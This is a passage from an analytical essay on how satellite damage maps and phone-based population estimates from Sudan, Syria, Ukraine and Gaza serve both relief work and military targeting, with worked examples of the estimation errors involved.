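A publisher that wants to warn civilians without helping an attacker can delay publication, leave out the coordinates, give a less precise location or warn people privately, but each option has a drawback.

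Delaying publication protects moving subjects more than fixed ones. A helicopter may be gone in three hours, so a report published a week later would be almost useless for attacking it, but a road or a barracks will still be there. *Sudan* (Card, Plasmati and colleagues, 2013), a later history of the conflict by the same Harvard team, compared archive images with more than 2,000 reports of incidents from January 2011 to mid-2012. Because it was published so late, it is unlikely to help anyone plan a strike, but it also cannot serve as a warning.

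Leaving out coordinates does little to hide a location if the publisher prints the image, because readers can match a river bend or a crossroads with free satellite maps. Notley and Webb-Gannon describe how Eliot Higgins, a British citizen with no formal training, used free images to help verify evidence of illegal arms trading in Syria. An intelligence officer could use similar methods to locate a base from a picture. Cropping the picture or leaving it out makes this harder, but it also prevents outside experts from checking the analysis.

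A private warning can be more exact than a published report. The publisher might, for example, phone village leaders to tell them which road to avoid. But a private warning reaches fewer people, and if it goes only to leaders on one side, it may amount to military intelligence for that side. The project chose to publish, and timed its reports for the morning news in East Africa. Times Higher Education's *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict* quotes one of its staff as saying, "We don't directly warn anyone."

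### Rounding a location to 0.01 degree

Suppose an analyst sees artillery outside a village near Velm, at 12.3464° north, 30.7581° east. Publishing those figures would give the artillery's position to within about 10 metres, so the analyst publishes them rounded to two decimal places, as 12.35° north, 30.76° east.

At this latitude, 0.01 degree is about 1.11 km from north to south and 1.09 km from east to west. The guns could be anywhere in a square of about 1.2 square kilometres, or 120 hectares. In this case rounding has moved the published point 400 metres north and 200 metres east of the guns, so the error is

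√(400² + 200²) ≈ 450 metres.

An enemy gunner who fires at the published point will miss. If one shell destroys everything within 50 metres, it covers about 0.8 hectares, and the gunner would need roughly 150 shells to cover the 1.1 km square. That is an obstacle for a poorly supplied armed group, but a force with a drone can search the square instead. If the camera sees a strip 200 metres wide, six passes at 50 km/h would cover the square in about eight minutes.

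Rounding the coordinates may lead a careful gunner to hold fire, but it can also make an attack more dangerous for the villagers, because a reckless gunner may shell the whole square, including the homes in it.

The villagers need to know which way to leave. Two tracks run east from the village, 400 metres apart, and the guns are beside the southern one. The map's rounded point falls on the northern track, so a family that trusts the map will take the southern track and walk up to the guns.

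The analyst can avoid this by publishing the whole square instead of a single point. The family would then see that both tracks may be dangerous and could wait or leave to the west. Radio presenters could tell people to avoid the southern track without giving figures, although the enemy may be listening too. Rounding to 0.1 degree would hide the guns in a square about 11 km wide, but the warning would cover too many villages for most people to act on it.

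### Yale's laboratory and the Centre for Information Resilience

After war broke out between the Sudanese army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in April 2023, Raymond began working on Sudan again, this time as head of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab. According to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*, the State Department funded the lab's early reports on the war. The United States was helping to broker ceasefire talks at the time. Raymond said the lab had to show perpetrators that it could see them, but without giving them "an intelligence advantage".

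The work had become much faster. Satellites now photographed some places several times a day, and Raymond's colleagues had adapted a NASA crater-finding algorithm to find the roofs of traditional huts and count burned ones faster. Automated damage detection also leaves publishers less time to consider what to hold back.

In April 2026 the lab reported activity consistent with military assistance to the RSF at an Ethiopian army base. *Military Assistance to RSF Occurring at ENDF Base in Asosa, Ethiopia* (Andersen, Chausse and colleagues, 2026) named the base and its town but gave no coordinates in its summary or main table. Leaving them out gave the base little protection, because anyone can look up an army base in a named town. The ten-day delay between the newest images, taken on 29 March, and publication on 8 April protected it more. The analysts counted 200 "technicals", light trucks that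 can carry heavy guns, on 18 February and none on 9 March. On 29 March the number rose from 25 to 35 in about seven hours. An attacker could not tell from these figures how many trucks would be there on the day of publication.

Other details could remain useful for longer. Andersen and colleagues described fuel tanks that had stood at the base for years, as well as new fighting positions and a bunker under construction at the nearby airport. Sudan's army could use that information to plan a strike. The table also gave the exact times of two images, which could help troops work out when to hide, although satellite orbits are mostly public.

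The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that monitors the war through its Sudan Witness project, publishes coordinates with its images. CIR's *RSF activity and conflict impact in Kordofan* (2026), which used images from as late as 21 January 2026, located the damaged town of Habila to 0.01 degree and new trenches to 0.001 degree, about 110 metres. It located the market in El Fula to eight decimal places, or about a millimetre. That is too precise for a market, so the figure was probably copied from mapping software without rounding.

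There is a good argument for being precise about where the trenches run. CIR feared they might trap civilians, as a similar trench had during the RSF's 18-month siege of El Fasher. Civilians need this information to get out of a city, and the soldiers who dug the trenches already have it.

The same article gave the location of a camp for displaced people in the north of El Obeid to 0.01 degree, beside satellite images showing how it had grown. Rounding the coordinates does little to protect a camp pictured beside them. The camp was probably already well known locally, and aid workers could use the images to plan deliveries. But CIR also cited reports of drone strikes on El Obeid that month, including one that had allegedly killed ten civilians. CIR could have published the growth in the number of tents, named only the city, and sent the images privately to relief agencies.

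## Building-damage maps made from satellite images

The analysts in Sudan examined one army base or trench at a time. A damage assessment has to grade every building in a city, and software increasingly does the initial grading. It estimates the overall damage to a district fairly well but is much less reliable about a single building.

### How a model grades damage from two photographs

The usual method compares two high-resolution satellite photographs of the same place, one from before the damage and one from after.

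1. Engineers mark the outline of every building on the "before" image. They can use a separate model for this or take the outlines from a public map such as OpenStreetMap. They avoid the "after" image because a flattened building has no clear edges.
2. They align the two images. Satellites rarely photograph a place twice from exactly the same angle, so the outlines can sit a few metres off.
3. They run both images through the same neural network, which turns each one into a grid of numbers describing edges, textures and shapes. An unchanged building produces similar numbers both times.
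4. The last layers of the network use the numbers from both dates to calculate, for every pixel, the probability of each damage level.
5. The software averages these probabilities inside each outline and gives the building the most probable level.

The engineers first train the network on image pairs that people have already graded, adjusting it until its grades come close to the human ones.

Suppose the averages for one house in Velm are 10% for no damage, 15% for minor damage, 30% for major damage and 45% for destroyed. The map will show the house as destroyed, although the model gave a 55% chance that it was not. Anyone who has only the finished map cannot tell this house from one that averaged 99% for destroyed.

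### The xBD dataset and the xView2 challenge

The best-known training data for this method came from the US Defense Department. In 2019 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a prize competition called xView2. The department's *Eye In the Sky* announced it as a way to automate damage assessment after disasters.

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset behind the competition. It has 22,068 images covering about 45,000 square kilometres, from 19 natural disasters and no wars. It contains 850,736 building outlines, but the damage labels add up to exactly half that number, 425,368. Each building therefore seems to be counted twice, once in the image taken before the disaster and once in the image taken after, so the number of separate buildings is probably 425,368.

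The team wanted one scale for every kind of disaster, so it wrote the Joint Damage Scale with advice from NASA, the US emergency agency FEMA, California's fire service and the California Air National Guard. The scale runs from 0 (no damage) to 3 (collapsed, burned or disappeared). Missing roof parts or visible cracks count as minor damage, and a partly collapsed wall or roof as major. Annotators graded the buildings, and experts who checked random samples found 2–3% of the labels wrong and corrected them.

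Researchers usually report a model's precision, recall and F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. Gupta and colleagues' starter model had an F1 score of only 0.27 and found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage.

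The competition drew more than 2,000 submissions. According to *xFBD* (2022), finding the buildings counted for 30% of the score and grading the damage for 70%. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* reports an "80% damage assessment success rate" for the winners, which appears to be an F1 score of about 0.8, not the share of buildings graded correctly. The test was easier than a real emergency. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) explains that the test images came from disasters that were also in the training data.

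DIU says responders used the winning models in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, the California wildfires of 2020 and several hurricanes. Risk and Resilience Hub reports that rescue teams in Turkey used xView2 after the earthquake of February 2023, though Gupta acknowledged that it had been hard to get teams on the ground to start using it. Gupta also worked with Microsoft researchers on damage estimates for four Turkish cities. *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimated from images of the first three days that the earthquake had damaged or destroyed 3,849 buildings. Researchers still use xBD to test new methods, as in *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026).

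### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, of which shelling has destroyed 500. A detector finds 90% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

0.90 × 500 = 450 correct alarms

0.05 × 9,500 = 475 false alarms

The detector grades 9,475 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, an accuracy of almost 95%, but more than half of the 925 buildings it flags as destroyed are still standing. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 times as many intact buildings as destroyed ones. A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct in a town that shelling has flattened.

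| Destroyed buildings out of 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A relief team can live with 475 false alarms. It can send surveyors to the 925 flagged buildings instead of all 10,000, and each false alarm costs one wasted visit. If the team needs only a total, it can correct the count without visiting anyone, provided it knows the detector's error rates and they hold in this town. It subtracts the false alarms it would expect if every building were intact, which is 5% of 10,000, and divides by the difference between the two rates:

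(925 − 500) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 500.

The 50 destroyed buildings that the detector misses are a bigger problem, because the surveyors have no reason to visit them.

A strike planner cannot use the correction, because it gives the right total without showing which buildings are wrongly listed as destroyed. At two homes to a building and five people to a home, as in Velm, the 475 standing buildings on the "destroyed" list could house 4,750 people. A planner who relied on the list would leave those people out of the collateral damage estimate for any strike nearby. Aid agencies get the same errors from the detector, but their surveyors find them when they visit the buildings.

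### War damage in Syria and Mariupol

War damage is often less concentrated than earthquake damage, so false alarms are a bigger problem. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (2020), Mueller, Hersh and colleagues trained a network on 23 satellite images of Aleppo from 2011 to 2017. They divided the populated area into more than 95,000 small squares and took their labels from UNOSAT, whose analysts had marked destroyed buildings by eye on four dates. Because almost nobody was rebuilding, the team assumed that destroyed buildings stayed destroyed and that buildings intact on one date had been intact before. This let them label most of the images in between and produced more than two million examples.

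Even in Aleppo, only 2.8% of the squares contained a destroyed building in September 2016. The network's average precision was 0.82 on a test sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact squares, but 0.11 at the real proportions. A second model, which used the scores of neighbouring squares and of earlier and later images, raised average precision to 0.33. At the setting that detected half of the destruction, about seven in ten of the system's alarms were still false.

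Results for other Syrian cities depended heavily on the amount of destruction. Average precision was 0.56 in Homs, where 8% of the labelled squares were destroyed, and 0.12 in Daraa, where 1% were. Mueller and colleagues concluded that people should check the alarms, especially in lightly damaged cities.

*Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on images of disasters would work in a war. The team, which included a member of the Italian Red Cross, applied four networks from the winning xView2 entry to Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russian forces besieged in 2022. Damage grades for 6,310 buildings came from engineers and UNOSAT's maps.

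Without further training, the best of the four disaster-trained networks had an F1 score of 0.47 at sorting buildings into undamaged, moderately damaged, and severely damaged or destroyed. After retraining on three quarters of the area, the best scored 0.59 on the remaining quarter. On the simpler question of whether a building was damaged at all, retraining raised the best score from 0.60 to 0.69. Shell holes and burnt-out flats look little like hurricane damage, and the networks did worst on moderate damage, scoring 0.31 to 0.42 before retraining and 0.67 to 0.72 after it.

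Prior training on xBD helped less than might be expected. A network that Risso and colleagues trained only on Mariupol scored 0.56, and one trained on xBD first scored 0.59. Local examples mattered more, but few exist at the start of a war.

### Models that judge a house by its street

The best scores on xBD have barely changed since the competition. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared nine models and found F1 scores, averaged over the four damage levels, between 0.79 and 0.82, with the highest from the xView2 winner of 2020. They then asked whether the models relied on the building itself or on its surroundings, since in most disasters damaged houses are near other damaged houses.

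Every model tested missed between a third and a half of isolated damaged buildings, meaning those where fewer than a quarter of the neighbours within about 30 metres were also damaged.

Next, the researchers cut buildings out of their surroundings and pasted them elsewhere without altering the buildings' pixels. After events other than floods, the models classified a damaged house pasted among intact ones as damaged in only 11–23% of cases, and an intact house pasted among ruins as damaged in 73–87%. When the researchers removed the house and left an empty plot among ruins, the models still detected damage there 56–89% of the time.

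To reduce errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours, the researchers added two smaller models to an existing one. One takes in only the building, and the other was trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. The additions removed 8–18% of these errors and slightly raised the overall score, but the combined models still missed more than a third of isolated damaged buildings.

Guo and colleagues list missile and artillery strikes among the causes of isolated damage. These models do worst on cases like a single house destroyed by a guided bomb in an intact street, which armed forces also have to judge in battle damage assessments. A relief agency would have the same difficulty in a town that has been hit a few times, though less in one that has been hit thousands of times.

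### Mapping Ukraine with free radar images

High-resolution photographs of a whole country are too expensive for most aid agencies, and clouds can hide the ground for weeks. Radar from the European satellite Sentinel-1 avoids both problems, because it works day and night and through cloud, and anyone may download the results. The satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. The corner between a wall and the street returns a strong, steady echo, and the strength of that echo usually changes when the wall falls.

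Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, used this to estimate damage across the country. The project was partly a collaboration with the ICRC. For each point on a grid with 10-metre spacing, the method works as follows:

1. It collects all the echoes from a year before the invasion, as a record of the normal state.
2. It collects the echoes from a later three-month period.
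3. It summarises each set with seven statistics, such as the average, the highest value and the spread. Sentinel-1 records two kinds of echo, so this gives 28 numbers.
4. A random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, turns the 28 numbers into a damage score between 0 and 1. The team trained it on places that UNOSAT's analysts had marked as destroyed or severely damaged.
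5. The software lays building outlines over the grid and averages the scores under each building.

The user chooses the score above which a building counts as damaged. Suppose a house in Velm covers all of one grid cell that scores 0.8 and half of another that scores 0.4. Its average score, weighted by area, is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The house counts as damaged with the team's recommended cutoff of 0.655, but not with a cutoff of 0.7.

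In a test on fourteen areas it had not trained on, the model found 84.6% of the damaged places at a cutoff of 0.5, and 67.1% of the places it flagged were damaged. At a higher cutoff of 0.655, 90% of the flagged places were damaged, but the model found only 46.5% of the damage.

The 90% figure comes from a sample in which roughly a third of the examples were damaged, as calculated from the published error rates. At the same error rates, the town of 10,000 buildings with 500 destroyed would have about 230 correct alarms and 260 false ones.

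Dietrich and colleagues estimated that the war had damaged more than 400,000 of Ukraine's 15 million larger buildings in its first two years. In the test, the model wrongly flagged 2.7% of undamaged places. If that rate held for all 15 million buildings, there would be about 400,000 false alarms. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because the team discarded buildings that the model had already flagged in the year before the invasion. But the model assessed each building over eight three-month periods, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. The national total is therefore uncertain, but the pattern on the map is credible because the damage is concentrated along the front, reaching 42.6% of buildings in the Bakhmut district.

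The researchers say their method "cannot confirm damage to an individual building". They offer it as a way to find areas that deserve a closer look. They put it online so that users can choose their own region and dates, and an army can use the website too.

### How UNOSAT assesses Gaza

UNOSAT relies mainly on human analysts to assess damage in Gaza. They grade the three more serious classes of damage themselves, using signs such as debris to decide how confident they are. DIU lists UNOSAT as an xView2 user, but UNOSAT's description of its Gaza method does not mention an xView2 model.

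Software assigns the fourth class, "possibly damaged", to any building within 75 metres of a crater or 15 metres of a damaged building. A crater in a Velm street could put every building in a circle of 1.8 hectares into this class, even if their roofs look untouched. If the circle held 15 buildings with two homes each, up to six of the 30 homes (20%) would count as damaged under UNOSAT's housing conversion.

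The rule makes sense for estimating a total, because blast breaks windows and cracks walls in ways that satellites cannot see. It resembles the shortcut that Guo and colleagues found, except that UNOSAT puts these buildings in a separate class. A user who merges the four classes into one "damaged" layer loses that distinction and could mistake an occupied house with an intact roof for a ruin.

The housing conversion uses 2017 data from the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, so the estimate leaves out flats added to houses since then.

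Repeated assessments also show changes that the overall percentage of damaged buildings does not. By 16 June 2026 Gaza had 201,290 damaged buildings, 134,422 of them destroyed, according to Altawell's *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says* (2026). Since UNOSAT's count of 11 October 2025, the day after the ceasefire took effect, the number of damaged buildings had risen by 1.5% and the number destroyed by 9%, so many buildings that were already damaged must have since been destroyed. UN News' *Gaza* (2026) says that the UN agency for Palestine refugees had received reports, which it could not verify, of demolitions in areas under Israeli military control.

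In its catalogue record, UNOSAT (2025) describes the July 2025 data as preliminary and not yet validated in the field. Ground checks were hard to make during the war. People who download the data may not realize they are preliminary if they don't read the record.

### What a relief map can add to battle damage assessment

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three stages. Physical damage assessment estimates how badly a strike damaged the target. Functional damage assessment estimates whether the target still works and how long repairs would take. Target system assessment considers the whole network the target belongs to, such as an enemy's air defences or fuel supply.

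Suppose an air force has bombed a warehouse in Velm where an armed group stored shells. To assess the physical damage, the air force estimates how much of the warehouse is left. To assess the functional damage, it asks whether the group can still store shells there, for example in an undamaged cellar. To assess the effect on the target system, it asks whether the group's guns are running short of shells, which depends on the group's other stores and its trucks.

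A relief map can contribute most to the physical stage, but its timing limits its use even there. A map made from UNOSAT's July and October 2025 images of Gaza shows only that damage happened at some point between the two dates. It does not show who caused the damage or with what weapon. A modern air force usually has drone video or its own satellite images within hours and would learn little from the map. The map would be more useful to an armed group or a small army that has neither.

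Damage maps made for relief work add little to the functional stage of damage assessment, which judges whether a structure still works. The exception is damage that makes the answer obvious, such as a collapsed bridge. Dietrich and colleagues matched their damage estimates with the recorded uses of 1.8 million Ukrainian buildings and found likely damage to 126 medical buildings and six military ones. Knowing a building's use does not show whether it still works. For example, a hospital with an intact roof may have closed for lack of power.

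Damage totals for whole sectors come closer to a target system assessment. OCHA's September 2026 snapshot reports that 74% of Gaza's road network is destroyed and another 13% damaged. Aid agencies need these figures to plan deliveries, and a military could use them to estimate how well an enemy can still move supplies.

False alarms are less of a problem in battle damage assessment than missed damage, because a strike has usually hit something. If an air force struck 100 buildings and destroyed 80, the detector from the earlier example would mark 72 of the 80 as destroyed, along with one of the 20 that survived. Of the 27 buildings marked as standing, eight would already be destroyed, and a force that bombed all 27 again would hit those eight unnecessarily. If the detector found only 60% of the destroyed buildings, a typical rate for isolated damage in Guo and colleagues' tests, 32 of the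 51 buildings marked as standing would already be destroyed.

### Whether xView2 models entered military use

The Defense Department ran xView2, so the competition's models could easily have passed into battle damage assessment. DIU lists the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images for the armed forces and disaster responders, as a partner and user. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for AI, was another partner. The winning code is public. Gupta told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the aim was to "get operational use cases out into the [Defense Department] community".

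He added that the best way to do so was to help first responders, naming California's fire service and National Guard. DIU's list of deployments also includes only fires and storms. Neither DIU's account nor the Pentagon's announcement mentions battle damage assessment.

This evidence supports a grade of "possible reuse". A contract, budget line or training manual showing that an xView2 model was used to assess strikes would raise the grade to "documented". Published research is easy to misread on this point because engineers shorten "building damage assessment" to BDA, which is also the military abbreviation for "battle damage assessment".

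Reuse in the other direction is documented. Risso and colleagues took models from a Pentagon competition and tested them for humanitarian work in Mariupol.

### Open licences as a control on reuse

xBD and UNOSAT's Gaza data both come with Creative Commons licences, standard terms that let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. The xView2 terms, quoted in the fast.ai forum thread *Interesting challenge project*, released xBD to competitors under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. This licence requires users to credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms, and it bans commercial use. UNOSAT's July 2025 data carry the CC BY-SA licence, which allows commercial use.

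These conditions do little to restrict an army. The non-commercial clause concerns use for profit or payment, so a contractor that sold a targeting product built on xBD might breach it, but an army's own analysts could argue that their work is not commercial. Users have to give credit and share adaptations only if they pass the material on, and an intelligence staff normally keeps its products secret. Copyright protects a map or dataset but generally not the facts in it, so an officer who learns from UNOSAT's map that a building has collapsed does not need a licence to use that fact.

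The US government may not need the public licence to use xBD. The Defense Department paid for the work, and the notice on Gupta and colleagues' paper refers only users outside the US government to the copyright terms. The notice covers only the paper, but the department probably has similar rights to the dataset.

A publisher could ban military use in its licence, as some AI developers have done. The data would no longer meet the Open Definition, which UNOSAT's catalogue record links to and which requires a licence to permit use for any purpose. A ban could also shut out people the publisher wants to help. The California Air National Guard, for example, is a military force that advised on xBD's damage scale, checked the labels and is on DIU's list of users.

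Enforcement would be even harder, because the copyright owner would have to discover the breach inside a secret file and then sue. In the United States, a copyright owner who sues the federal government can generally win only money, not a court order to stop.

Restricting access to images limits damage mapping more than restricting access to labels does. Dietrich and colleagues note that satellite companies that release free images after natural disasters do not usually do so in wars. This slows everyone who wants to map war damage, but it affects aid agencies and researchers more than a well-funded air force. Radar mapping does not face this barrier because Sentinel-1 images are free.

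Publishers can also withhold part of a map, as some analysts did in Sudan. When UNOSAT assessed Aleppo, it left out several zones because they contained non-civilian buildings. Mueller and colleagues trained their model on UNOSAT's labels for the rest of the city, then tested it on the omitted zones. In one of them, the Ramouse neighbourhood, the model detected the heavy destruction that followed attacks in the summer of 2016. Nothing suggests that a military used the result, but the test produced a damage map of a zone that the UN had chosen not to assess.

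## Gaza: a population map used for evacuation and for strike approval

A damage map shows which buildings are still standing but not how many people are inside them. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used mobile phone signals to estimate how many people are inside. Officers used the estimates to see how far residents had obeyed evacuation orders, to decide where troops could operate, and to forecast how many civilians an air strike would endanger.

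Most of the soldiers who have described the system spoke anonymously, because Israel bars them from discussing it. The fullest account is a New York Times article, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), which draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

### From phone signals to a number for each building

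The military divided Gaza into about 620 blocks, most of them covering a few streets. It estimated how many phones were working in each block from the signals that cell towers received, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. The result served as the share of residents who had stayed. To estimate the number of people in one building, officers typically assumed that its residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the block:

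people expected in the building = pre-war residents × (phone activity now ÷ phone activity before the war)

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* gives the example of a house where ten people used to live, which counts as holding five if activity in the block has halved. Two intelligence sources described the same calculation in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). In their account, an estimated 80% of the residents had left, so a house of ten counted as two.

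Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that intelligence officers routinely used this method when they lacked better data. Officers sometimes took more care by hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or by tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. But early in the war they were pursuing so many low-ranking fighters that they often lacked the time.

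Other accounts describe a system that used more data. A Washington Post investigation published at about the same time said that software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage to count the civilians in an area, and that an app called Map It gave soldiers live estimates of potential civilian casualties in evacuated places. The Times of Israel, as summarised by Dawn, added information from local sources to the list of inputs. These accounts are compatible with the simple formula if the extra data improved the total for a block and officers then applied that block's rate to each house, but better data on a block does not show who is in a particular house unless somebody looks at it.

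### Following the evacuation and moving troops

On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military told everyone in northern Gaza to go south within 24 hours. Reuters' *Israeli military orders Gazans to leave northern half of territory* (2023) put the area's population at 1.19 million, using Palestinian official projections. Within days, the military showed New York Times reporters a live map of the north. Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), a summary of their report, says neighbourhoods appeared white or red while most residents were still there, then turned yellow and later green as people left. Journalists reported that the system was tracking more than a million phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so the military was following nearly all of them.

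A general told the Times that the map's colours let a brigade commander "know if you can or can't use your tank, your infantry." Officers also told journalists that the map informed the choice of weapons. On 6 November, a military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, said he hoped the remaining residents would leave, because troops would then be "less limited or restricted because of the presence of civilians", according to Reuters (2023). The military's own statements therefore show that it used the evacuation map to plan ground operations. An army has good reason to find out where civilians are before it sends in tanks, and is legally expected to do so, but there is a danger that a commander may treat green as permission to attack.

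The meaning of green also varies between accounts, so the colour alone does not show how many people remain. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) described a control room in Beersheba where officers watched 623 zones. Green marked places that up to 75% of residents had left, so a green block with 1,000 pre-war residents could still hold 250 or more. In 2025, +972's sources said green meant that between 0 and 20% remained, which would be at most 200 people in the same block.

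Residents got a public version of the block map in December 2023, after the United States had pressed Israel to reduce civilian deaths (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). Leaflets carried a QR code linking to the map, and residents had to find their own block number. The Guardian's *IDF evacuation maps* (2023) examined a leaflet for the town of Bani Suheila and found that the block numbers in its text did not fully match the area circled on its map. The circle also cut some blocks in half.

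People could open the map only with power and an internet connection. On the evening of 4 December, a communications blackout hit nearly all of Gaza. Without a connection, a family could not check whether its block had to leave. Its phones also stopped registering with the towers, so the block would look emptier to the officers in Beersheba.

### Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Hours after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli military leaders allowed mid-ranking officers to risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when targeting the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, the limit had rarely reached ten. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten people in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

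With limits like these, the assumed evacuation rate strongly affects which strikes an officer can approve. For each limit, the table shows the most pre-war residents a building can have while the formula's estimate stays within that limit.

| Share of residents assumed to remain | Limit of 20 civilians | Limit of 10 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 residents | 10 residents |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
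| 20% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 200 | 100 |

If officers believe that 80% of a neighbourhood's residents have left, they estimate that 20 people remain in an apartment building that housed 100. Whether an estimate falls within the limit affects how senior the person judging the strike's proportionality must be, but it does not determine whether the strike is proportionate.

No published order or official finding confirms that the military used the formula to approve strikes. The evidence is testimony from Kingsley's 17 sources and +972 Magazine's two, whose accounts largely agree. +972 had reported earlier, in April 2024, that software miscounted the non-combatants in each household. The military did not answer the Times's questions about the model, but said in general that its methods, including its digital technologies, "adhere to the rules of law".

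Evacuation may not have been the block system's first purpose. According to Just Security, the military had long divided Gaza into 620 sectors. If the military also had the harm formula before the war, it reused a strike-planning system for evacuation, rather than the reverse.

### Why a correct block total can be wrong for every building

Suppose a block had 100 buildings with ten people in each before the war. Half of the 1,000 residents have left, and the other 500 have crowded into 20 buildings, perhaps because those have cellars or a working well. Those 20 buildings now hold 25 people each, and the other 80 are empty.

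The phone data correctly show that half the residents remain, and the formula puts five people in every building. The total is exactly right:

100 × 5 = 500.

The number for each building is wrong. The formula is 20 people too low for the 20 crowded buildings and five too high for the 80 empty ones. The average error is

(20 × 20 + 80 × 5) ÷ 100 = 8 people per building,

which is larger than the estimate of five.

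An aid agency can use an estimate of an area's population without knowing which buildings people are in. For example, it can send 500 rations to one distribution point, and people can walk there from wherever they are sheltering. If it delivers door to door instead, drivers who find a house empty can take the food to occupied ones.

The formula's errors do not cancel out over many strikes, because the air force does not pick buildings at random. The average building in this block holds five people, but a staff hunting a fighter waits until it believes he is at home, and every occupied building here holds 25. Ten such strikes would be forecast to put 50 people at risk and would endanger 250. Each would also fall within a limit of ten or 20 on paper, although the true figure exceeds both. For an ammunition store in one of the empty buildings, the formula overestimates the risk and could hold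 up a strike that would hurt nobody.

Three officers told the Times that the model ignored this tendency of people to gather in wartime. On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were on the bottom two floors. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Because most of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have given a much lower number of occupants, for example four if the remaining share was 25%. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. The case shows how large the formula's error can be, but the military has not said what estimate it made for the house, so it is unclear whether officers used the formula there.

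+972 reported a similar gap at a school that Israel bombed in spring 2025, where the strike killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. The formula works especially badly for schools that serve as shelters, because they had few or no residents before the war and may now hold hundreds.

### The data in the evacuation website's source code

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be the Israeli military's working data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the code held population figures, information on civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, a cumulative number of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The troop data matched the positions of Israeli forces in mid-November 2023, when they held most of northern Gaza but had not yet entered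 Khan Younis.

Human Rights Watch thought that the data resembled the evacuation monitoring system described in press reports and could also have been used to project civilian harm. It could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used them. It sent the military detailed questions on 13 May and had received no answer by September, according to its press release. The file shows population, troops and attacks together, which fits the soldiers' accounts, but it is not a strike record.

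The surnames alone were a danger because anyone who opened the code could see which families were concentrated in which block. Feuding clans or armed groups could have used that information. Human Rights Watch reported the exposure to Israel's data protection authority.

The population figures were consistent with census data about ten years old. Palestinian censuses took place in 2007 and 2017, so the exact source is unclear. According to Just Security, over a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born a decade earlier. At 2.5% growth a year, a house of ten people would have grown to about 13 in that time, so half its residents would be more than six people instead of five.

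Power cuts are a larger problem. Israel cut its power lines to Gaza early in the war, and the territory's only power station stopped for lack of fuel. For example, a block of 1,000 people with 500 phones might have 600 people and 300 phones left. If a third of those phones have flat batteries, the towers register 200. The formula then gives the share of people remaining as 40% instead of 60%, and the number in a house of ten as four instead of six.

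Many people have no phone, including young children and some elderly people. The formula compares the block only with itself, so this does not distort the result if they leave at the same rate as phone owners, but it does if they stay behind more often. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, told +972 that no neighbourhood in Gaza was fully evacuated, and that elderly and disabled people, pregnant women and orphans remained because nobody could help them leave. If 200 of the block's 1,000 people stay and only 50 of them have phones, the formula gives a remaining share of 10%, half the true figure.

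Cell towers locate a phone only roughly, so a phone that seems to be in one block may be in the next. The estimates also went out of date quickly, and eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to the armed group Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

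From November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. In the same months, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to make more use of drones to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. The Israeli military seldom compared its forecasts with the number of people a strike had killed, so officers had no routine way to discover the errors.

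### Whether aid agencies used the same map

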